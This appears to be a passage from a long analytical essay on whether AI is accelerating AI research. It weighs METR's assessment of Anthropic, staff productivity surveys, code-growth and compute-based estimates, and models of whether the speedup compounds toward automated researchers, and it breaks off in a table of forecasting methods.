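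The number of releases may understate the gain, since a team that releases software once a month can put more into each version. Demirer and colleagues therefore also measured how much people used new software. The number of new applications rose across four large marketplaces, but total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. Either the additional applications were poor, or users had not found them yet. These data leave out software that companies write for themselves, which would include most of an AI laboratory's research code.

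A laboratory doesn't need the public to discover its experiments, so it avoids the last of these obstacles. It still needs people to review code and choose what to run. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up the company's work, describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

The shrinking of gains between commits and releases only slightly favours the diffusion-limited view, because both camps expect such bottlenecks and differ over how long they will last. The trend across generations of tools is therefore more informative than the gap at one moment. With autocomplete alone, commits rose by about 40% and releases by 10%. With agents, the increases were 180% and 30%. Newer tools led to more finished software, but the gap between commits and releases widened.

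### What people say about their own work

Surveys are cheap and can cover work that isn't recorded on GitHub. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers were between 1.4x and 2x.

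AI can increase the speed of people's work more than its value because it changes which tasks they do. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on her main project and does what would have taken 45 hours without AI. She spends the other 10 hours building data dashboards that would have taken 75 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the speed gain is 3x. But she would never have spent 75 hours on dashboards. If they are worth only 15 hours of ordinary work to her, her week is worth 60 hours of ordinary work, a value gain of 1.5x.

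Value is the better measure for forecasting research automation, but it is harder to judge. METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two answers of 10x or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported lower gains than any other group. They may have been better calibrated because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was also far from representative.

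On one of the value questions, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. If people exaggerate by a similar proportion each year, the rise may be more trustworthy than the level. But respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory, and those who feel fast now may remember being slower than they were, which would exaggerate the rise.

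Estimates made by an AI have the same problem. METR (2026) collected 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff had done with Claude Code in January. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The implied time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures cover only tasks that the staff chose to give to Claude Code, and some of those tasks, like the dashboards, might never have been worth doing by hand.

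### Anthropic's surveys and its code

Uplift inside the leading laboratories matters most for the short-timelines view. Anthropic's surveys of its employees show a steep rise in self-reported uplift. In an early survey, employees said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card reported a survey of 16 people, whose estimates of their productivity gain ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway.

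That last condition removes some of the distortion from new, less valuable tasks, but people still have difficulty imagining their work without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that well-informed employees who have thought carefully about it would put the speedup closer to 1.5x.

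METR had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6. It objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The later poll was much larger, but that does not correct for errors that most respondents share.

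According to Anthropic's code records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original paper on time horizons, argues that the increase still implies an uplift of more than 2x for researchers.

In the simplest version of his argument, researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI has not helped with the other half. A standard economic formula then gives

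U = M^β

where U is the uplift, M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that coding used to take. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83x.

Kwa's estimate of the uplift depends little on σ, the ease with which extra code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon run out of uses for it, so they would write eight times as much only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speedup is enough to explain the increase, but each extra piece of code is worth more. Kwa gets an uplift between 2.75x and 2.91x for values of σ from 0.5 to 2, or between 2.3x and 2.7x if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. His central estimate is about 2.5x.

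The argument depends on eight times as many lines being eight times as much useful code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's line count is inflated by the middle estimate, 1.83 times, useful code increased 4.4x and Kwa's range drops to 1.8x to 2.1x. He doubts that padding explains most of the growth. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in spring 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

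Nate Rush, a METR colleague who helped run the 2025 trial, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. Rush estimates that if AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5x. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6x. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may write extra code because it has become fun. If the increase came mostly from people who build products, it would be weak evidence about research.

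The GitHub data support Rush's caution. Lines of code rose 17.3-fold, which would imply an uplift of about 4.2x by the same formula, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. Open-source releases are a poor stand-in for research results, but the comparison shows that lines of code can grow much faster than finished work. However, one of Kwa's assumptions lowers his estimate. If AI also makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, his simplest estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.2x.

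A speedup of 1.5x to 2.5x in mid-2026 seems more likely than 4x. A speedup in that range would do little to distinguish the two views, since even Newman's slow path includes a doubling. A 4x speedup would be much stronger evidence for short timelines, although overall progress would speed up by less than that. The difference between 2x and 4x is therefore worth measuring well, but neither surveys nor counts of lines of code can show which is right.

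### A more informative study

If people will no longer work without AI, a trial can compare a new model with an older one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. With Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

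Everyone kept access to AI, and no one could hold back a task. The score was the script's running time, so the result did not depend on people's impressions of their own speed. The 1.8x is the gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, and the full uplift from Fable 5 on this task would be larger if Opus 4.6 already helped.

The task was unusually favourable to AI. Anthropic tests its models on a similar task, making the training code for a small model run faster. Claude Mythos Preview, working alone, achieved a speedup of about 52x, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. A task with a clear score also doesn't test the choice of what to work on.

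The most informative study now would use the same random assignment inside an AI company, on the staff's own research. Before each release, the company could give the new model to some teams and leave others with the old one for a month or two. Assigning whole teams would reduce the sharing of code and results between groups. Managers who didn't know which model a team had used could rate the value of its work. This builds on METR's advice to survey managers rather than the people doing the work. A company has few teams, so it would have to pool results from several releases to get a precise answer.

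If each new model made teams' research 1.5 times as valuable, two new models in a year would more than double uplift. That would be hard to reconcile with a lasting human bottleneck. If new models instead kept improving scores on fixed tasks while managers saw no difference in the research, the bottleneck would be in the work that people still do.

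## Is AI already speeding up progress inside the leading labs?

Until an AI company runs such a trial on its own research teams, outsiders have to infer AI's effect from how fast the company's models improve. The most detailed attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. This estimate was the main reason the AI Futures Project brought its forecast dates forward that month. Outsiders can partly check the doubling, but the claim that AI caused most of it rests largely on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version.

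### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models. METR did not ask to try those models itself (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026), so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

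Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that was not already public. It dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

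### How much faster is Anthropic's index rising?

METR compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other choices in the analysis matter more, as METR's alternatives and two recalculations show. The recalculations are in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a series of LessWrong forum posts.

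| Calculation | AECI growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| dprkay, allowing for a one-time jump when Claude Mythos arrived | 1.63x |
| dprkay, with the jump and a ten-week delay before growth speeds up | 1.69x |

The range from 1.1x to 2.9x comes from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Changing the assumption can stretch or compress the top of the scale, where the newest models are. According to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The scores alone therefore can't rule out a very small acceleration.

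METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4x when it included other developers' models. AECI may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case 1.9x is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would be a weaker reason to lower the 1.9x figure.

The unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes it less plausible that Mythos caused a single jump, with progress equally fast before and after it. Mythos could have caused such a jump because it belongs to a larger family of models than Anthropic's previous best. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considered this a valid reading of the public data. METR dated each unreleased model to when most Anthropic employees could use it.

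But a jump and a steeper trend can occur together. Allowing for both, dprkay estimates an acceleration of 1.6x to 1.7x, and suspects the true rate was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the change. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025. The baseline period also includes the arrival of reasoning models, when progress across the industry sped up, according to Epoch AI. If Anthropic's models were already improving faster by the middle of 2025, an average that starts in March 2024 is too low a baseline for judging later progress.

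Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3x or 3x. They based this on AECI and unpublished evidence, and the estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. Research taste, which models still seem to lack, contributes little to scores on such tasks, so improving twice as fast on AECI doesn't mean that Anthropic is approaching SAR twice as fast.

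There is much less evidence about other companies. According to dprkay's reading of OpenAI's figures, the OpenAI researchers who use AI most doubled their spending on it between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to about $7,500 a day each. That shows how much OpenAI relies on AI, but not how much faster its models are improving.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. If overall progress is now twice as fast, 80% of the increase would mean that AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast.

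The 80% figure is for October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AECI's growth since October 2025 therefore includes an early period when AI may have contributed little and a later one when it may have contributed most of the gain. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster.

The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more because AI writes the code. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, the speedup comes mainly from people running more experiments. People with short timelines expect this to happen before AI also takes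 over choosing the experiments.

Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic was also hiring during the baseline period, so hiring can explain an acceleration only if the research staff grew faster than before or the new hires were unusually good. Another researcher favored an explanation other than AI, which Anthropic redacted.

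### What the redactions hide

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in METR's assessment lists what its team saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they would show directly whether Anthropic was finding better methods faster. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the continuing acceleration are also missing.

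Readers can therefore examine the published AECI trend, but they can't check the 80%. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

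It's unclear whether Anthropic would have preferred a high or a low figure. When METR published, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), and investors might welcome faster progress. But Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, and a high figure would show his own company doing the opposite. METR depends on companies for access and said it could lose some of that access in future if it criticised redactions.

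One reason to trust METR's judgement is that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who takes short timelines seriously, had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

The strength of the evidence depends on how likely METR would be to report a doubling even if AI had contributed little. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of such a report is 0.5 if AI is close to automating research and 0.1 if it is not, since hiring, a slow baseline or the scale of the index might also produce one. The likelihood ratio is then 5. If the second probability is 0.25 instead, the ratio is only 2. Publishing the redacted evidence could change the ratio considerably, even if the estimate of 2x stayed the same.

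### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. The company added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

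The difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty, but Anthropic has a policy threshold at 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, defines a point of dramatic acceleration due to AI. In Cotra's summary, the policy sets two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
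- The speedup is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its filing to sell shares in the US, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

That depends partly on the baseline. The policy compares current progress with the fastest previous sustained rate, whereas METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, METR's 1.9x would be about 1.6x by the policy's standard. The condition about AI's role is easier to meet, since it requires only that AI is a plausible cause.

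METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than Cotra. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement was at least about the right quantity, how much AI speeds up research. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) had objected that the company overlooked the chance of a large speedup well before AI automated all of its research.

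Anthropic's published estimates also rose during the autumn, from an acceleration of at least 1.5x in the launch document for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7x in the one for a Haiku model. METR's estimate of 1.9x followed. All three draw on much the same index, with a few more models each time, so they are not independent confirmations.

### Why a doubling needs much more than twice the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that. Cotra works backwards from the doubling in three steps.

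As in *AI 2027*, AI's help speeds up only the software (algorithms and training methods), not the growth of training compute. In a simple version of this step, software normally supplies a share s of progress, and software gains become m times as fast. Then

overall acceleration = s × m + (1 − s)

For overall progress to double, software progress has to run at 3 times its normal rate if software supplies half of normal progress, or 2.5 times if it supplies two thirds. Cotra puts the figure at about 2.5x to 3x, but widens it to 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

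Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so doubling their working speed doesn't double their discoveries. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and combines them in a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If both powers are one half and compute stays fixed, the labour uplift must be the square of the software gain, so software gains of 2x to 3x require labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

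Cotra's last adjustment is for ideas becoming harder to find. A year at double speed uses up about two years' worth of the easier ideas, but the company has had only one year to hire more people. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift needed to hold the new pace keeps rising. She guesses that the required uplift might now be about 10x, and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

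A 10x uplift here is as if researchers could think, read, write and hold meetings ten times as fast, not as if each had nine assistants. Redwood Research defines a 4x uplift in the same way. A company has that uplift if it would be just as well off losing all its AI tools but having its technical staff work four times as fast.

Cotra notes that a 10x speedup is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal polls in October, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR called the result very loose evidence. Developers in earlier studies also misjudged even whether AI was helping them.

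Other estimates are much lower. Kwa (2026) estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code that researchers' uplift was about 2.5x in the spring, and his critics put it lower. Uplift may have risen quickly after that, but a high uplift in October can't explain fast progress in April. This makes it harder to believe that AI was doubling the pace of progress throughout the year.

The estimates fit together better if the overall acceleration was smaller for most of 2026. With dprkay's figure of 1.5x, software gains need to be only 1.75 to 2 times as fast. Squaring that, as Cotra does, gives a labour uplift of about 3x to 4x. Another possibility is that Anthropic also gave its researchers more chips.

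### Does computing power deserve much of the credit?

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. The extra experiments would account for much of the speedup that METR credits to AI.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because R&D compute is a different quantity. Denain and Wu, of Epoch AI, explain that before the final training run of a released model, companies spend computing power on experiments of various sizes, on generating artificial training data and on models they never release. Anthropic could have expanded all of that while the size of its final runs grew at the usual rate.

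Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose software gains have become 2.5 times as fast, in line with a doubling of overall progress. If R&D compute has stayed on its earlier trend, the whole gain has to come from labour, which requires an uplift of 2.5^(1/0.55), or about 5.3x. If R&D compute has also risen to 2.5 times its trend level, a labour uplift of 2.5x is enough, because the exponents on labour and compute add up to 1.

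The formula also lets us divide the credit among the inputs. To get each input's share, we multiply its exponent by the logarithm of the factor by which it grew, then divide by the sum of these products for all inputs.

| R&D compute relative to its earlier trend | Labour uplift needed | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 5.3x | 100% |
| 1.5x | 3.8x | 80% |
| 2.5x | 2.5x | 55% |

Tadepalli expects R&D compute to rise in proportion to labour, as in the bottom row. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI and 20% to other factors. If 45% of the share attributed to AI actually came from compute, AI accounts for 0.8 × 55% = 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%.

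Anthropic's staff give this some support. One said that only ideas and computing power held them back now, not code. But the proportional increase assumes each additional chip costs the same as the last. The cost probably rises, because extra computing power has to come from buying scarce chips or taking them away from paying customers and training.

Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, describes how Tadepalli answers this and two other objections. For AI to earn 80% of the credit, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. The second objection is that Anthropic might have been slow to move chips to research. It would then have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a company that watches its computing budget so closely. The third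 is that labour might matter far more than the formula assumes. Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that laboratories spend less on staff than on R&D compute. If a laboratory's budget reflects how much staff and chips each add to progress, labour's exponent should be below 0.55.

Anthropic's total spending suggests that the full proportional increase in R&D compute would have been difficult. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That total includes computing used to serve customers. If R&D compute had also been growing fourfold a year, reaching 2.5 times its trend within a year would have meant tenfold growth, which Anthropic could have managed only by shifting a much larger share of its chips to research. Reaching 1.5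 times the trend, or sixfold growth, seems more plausible. In that case, labour uplift would be about 3.8x, and AI would account for 80% of the combined contribution of labour and compute.

Part of the dispute is about what it means for AI to cause an acceleration. In Tadepalli's main case, if Anthropic lost its AI tools but kept the extra chips, software gains would fall from 2.5 times the old rate to about 1.5 times, which removes 66% of the increase. If it kept the tools but lost the chips, gains would fall to about 1.7 times, which removes 56%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. And if Anthropic expanded its experiments only because AI had made them easier to write, the whole gain would disappear without AI. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have counted the extra compute as part of AI's effect for this reason, which would make the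 80% and the 44% compatible.

If much of the gain depends on R&D compute, limits on that compute would slow progress more than METR's figures imply. That dependence would also mean that AI has sped up researchers' own work by less than Cotra calculates, which fits the lower estimates of uplift.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic offers to publish some of the missing data, with regular figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company allocates its computing power. It also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and check such figures. The most useful figure for this dispute would be growth in R&D compute before and after October 2025. If that growth rose from fourfold to about tenfold a year, Tadepalli's explanation would be right and a labour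 uplift of around 2.5x would be enough. If it stayed at fourfold, either AI has made Anthropic's researchers more than five times as productive, or something other than AI and computing power explains much of the acceleration, or overall progress has not doubled.

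## Would a speedup compound or run into bottlenecks?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, each new level of capability will arrive sooner, but the pace could then stay at that doubled rate. People who forecast short timelines expect the speedup to compound. Better AI would speed up research, which would produce still better AI, and each round would take less time than the last. Harder problems, scarce chips, slow training runs, missing data and tasks that AI can't yet do could all prevent this. The data so far fit both outcomes, because some of these bottlenecks would have little effect until AI had sped up researchers far more than it has.

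### When the loop gains speed

Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. The loop gains speed only if the extra research that better AI supplies outweighs the growing difficulty. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate the balance:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

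A more efficient algorithm needs less computing power to reach the same ability. Research inputs are the labour and computing power used to find such algorithms. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice each time research inputs double.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so each doubling of efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. In the simplest version of the model, which ignores the chips that experiments need, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, the next three take:

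| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

If r is 2, the doublings would come faster and faster, and efficiency would grow without bound within about ten months unless it reached some limit. If r is 0.5, the doublings would gradually slow down.

Because experiments need chips, r has to be higher for the loop to speed up. In the formula Tadepalli uses, labour has an exponent of 0.55. If R&D compute stays fixed, research inputs therefore grow only 55% as fast as AI labour, and r has to exceed about 1.8. The threshold would be lower if better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need.

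Estimates of r depend on how fast algorithms have improved, and published figures differ widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) combined a scale built from many benchmarks, similar to the ECI, with estimates of training compute to separate the effect of better software. Epoch AI reports that the training compute developers need to reach the same capability falls by a factor of about six each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead tracked the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. It cites an earlier estimate of a factor of three per year, which covered only the first stage of training and the years 2012 to 2023.

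Suppose research inputs grow fourfold a year, the rate You found for Anthropic's spending on computing.

| Yearly fall in compute needed for the same ability | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.8 |
| 6 times | 1.3 |
| 16 times | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 3.0 |

The implied values range from low enough for a speedup to die out to high enough for it to keep accelerating. The highest value is probably the least relevant to a leading company, because developers who are catching up can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's output. But research staff have probably grown more slowly than fourfold a year, which would raise every value in the table.

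Davidson also examines whether growing training compute biases estimates of r upward. Some new methods help more in large training runs, so they look better as compute grows than they would on a fixed stock of chips. In his invented example, a company's 2026 model used 3.3 times less compute than its 2025 algorithms would have needed. At the scale of the 2025 training run, the new algorithms reduced compute by a factor of only 2.5. Using the smaller figure lowers the estimated growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter. Davidson thinks the real distortion is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. But a correction of a quarter would take an r of 1.3 to just below 1. He asks AI companies to publish the figures needed to calculate the correction.

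### Would computing power hold research back?

Better algorithms seem to have contributed more to recent progress than bigger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated its training compute. If those overestimates have grown over time, outside analyses have credited too much progress to compute and too little to algorithms.

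The overall pace of progress is easier to double when software contributes a larger share of it. If software normally supplies 80% of progress instead of half, software has to improve only 2.25 times as fast, rather than three times.

This doesn't show that research could speed up without more chips for experiments. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that doubling R&D compute alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

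How much compute limits a speedup depends on how well extra labour can replace it. The table below compares Tadepalli's formula with one in which labour is a poorer substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5, assuming R&D compute stays on trend. The 0.5 is only illustrative.

| Labour uplift | Software progress, Tadepalli's formula | Software progress, labour a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
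| 10x | 3.5x | 2.0x |
| 100x | 12.6x | 2.2x |

Current measurements couldn't distinguish the two cases at an uplift of 2x, but at 100x one permits an explosion and the other hardly improves on 10x. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. This is weak evidence about much higher uplift, but it could become stronger. Doubling overall progress requires software to improve about 2.5 times as fast, which is above the 2.2x ceiling in the last column. So if the doubling is real and Anthropic's R&D compute has stayed on its trend, a bottleneck severe enough to impose that ceiling can't exist.

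In the spring, when its staff reported working four times as fast, Anthropic estimated that a doubling would need roughly ten times the uplift it observed, according to Redwood Research. Taken literally, that means about 40x. If METR is right about the autumn, either a doubling took much less uplift than that or something besides AI's help to researchers contributed a large part.

Compute may become scarcer just as AI needs more of it. If Anthropic's compute spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach an annual rate of about $640 billion by the third quarter of 2028. The AI Futures Model assumes that further coding gains matter less and less as a fixed supply of R&D compute becomes the limit. Lifland, one of its authors, expects companies with abundant AI labour to shift towards research that needs fewer experiments, which would ease the limit but probably not remove it.

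### Training time, data and the last tasks

Better algorithms speed up research only after a company has trained a model with them. If a training run takes three months, the cycle of finding better algorithms and training a model with them can be completed at most four times a year, however quickly AI finds new ideas. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added training runs to its forecasting model, and its estimated probability of very fast takeoffs fell.

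Data could also limit a speedup. The AI Futures Project assumed in December 2025 that progress on data would keep up with progress on algorithms. Lifland moved his own forecast to a later date partly because data might not keep up, especially if artificial data is a poor substitute for real data.

The limit may be tighter outside AI research. Tadepalli points out that sceptics often accept that AI could automate AI research but doubt that SAR would lead quickly to TED-AI, because skill in other fields requires data from those fields. METR's findings at Anthropic have no bearing on that step, so they give no reason to change a forecast that the loop will stall there.

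Tasks that AI can't do also limit the speedup, even if they are few. Suppose such tasks took up 10% of researchers' time before AI. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the work would go only ten times as fast. A 20x speedup is possible only if the human tasks originally took no more than 5% of the time.

With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow AC within a year, and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. So even forecasters with short timelines thought at the time that the loop could easily be slow.

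### How much depends on today's uplift

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used a simple model with three inputs to forecast AC. It assumes that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the extra speed that AI provides, which is zero when AI doesn't help. If uplift today is U₀, uplift at AC is U_AC and the extra speed doubles every T months, then

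months until AC = T × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x in August 2026, an uplift of 20x at AC, and a doubling time of five months for the extra speed (uplift minus 1). On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow 19-fold to reach AC, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift would reach 3x in January 2027, 5x in June and 9x in November, and AC would arrive in May 2028.

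Other starting values give very different dates:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the extra speed | Months until AC | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 5 months | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2x | 5 months | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 13 | September 2027 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 9 | May 2027 |

All of these starting values have some support. METR's second trial of developers gave 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thinks both are too low, and Anthropic's spring survey gave 4x. The central estimate depends much less on the uplift that corresponds to AC. The full AI Futures Model implies 32x, and using that value adds only three or four months to the estimate.

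The doubling time depends on the same staff surveys as the highest starting value. Between two surveys seven months apart, reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25x to 4x, so the gain above 1x doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos was above Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

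If staff exaggerate the extra speed by the same proportion each time, the surveys give the wrong level but the right doubling time. If the exaggeration has grown, the level is too high and the doubling time too short, and both errors make AC look closer than it is. Suppose true uplift rose only from 1.25x to 1.5x, which is Redwood Research's estimate of what well-informed staff would report. The extra speed would then have doubled once in seven months, and AC would arrive about three years after the spring survey.

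Tadepalli suggests checking the size of the speedup by asking what people would give up to keep their AI tools. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its R&D compute, to losing AI. He doubts its staff would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the formula behind Tadepalli's percentages, either answer implies a speedup of about 1.3x.

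People may find it easier to picture losing a third of their chips than working a month without AI, so this is a useful correction to the 12x that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But the researchers compared new AI with older AI. If GPT-5.2 had already made them 1.5 times as fast, their total uplift would be about 2x, Kokotajlo's estimate for August.

The simple model also assumes a constant doubling time, which is a middle case. A loop that gains speed would shorten the doubling time, and a bottleneck would lengthen it. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that small differences in how fast growth accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

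### The November 2026 methods

After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues forecast SAR in several ways.

| Method | What it does | SAR arrives |
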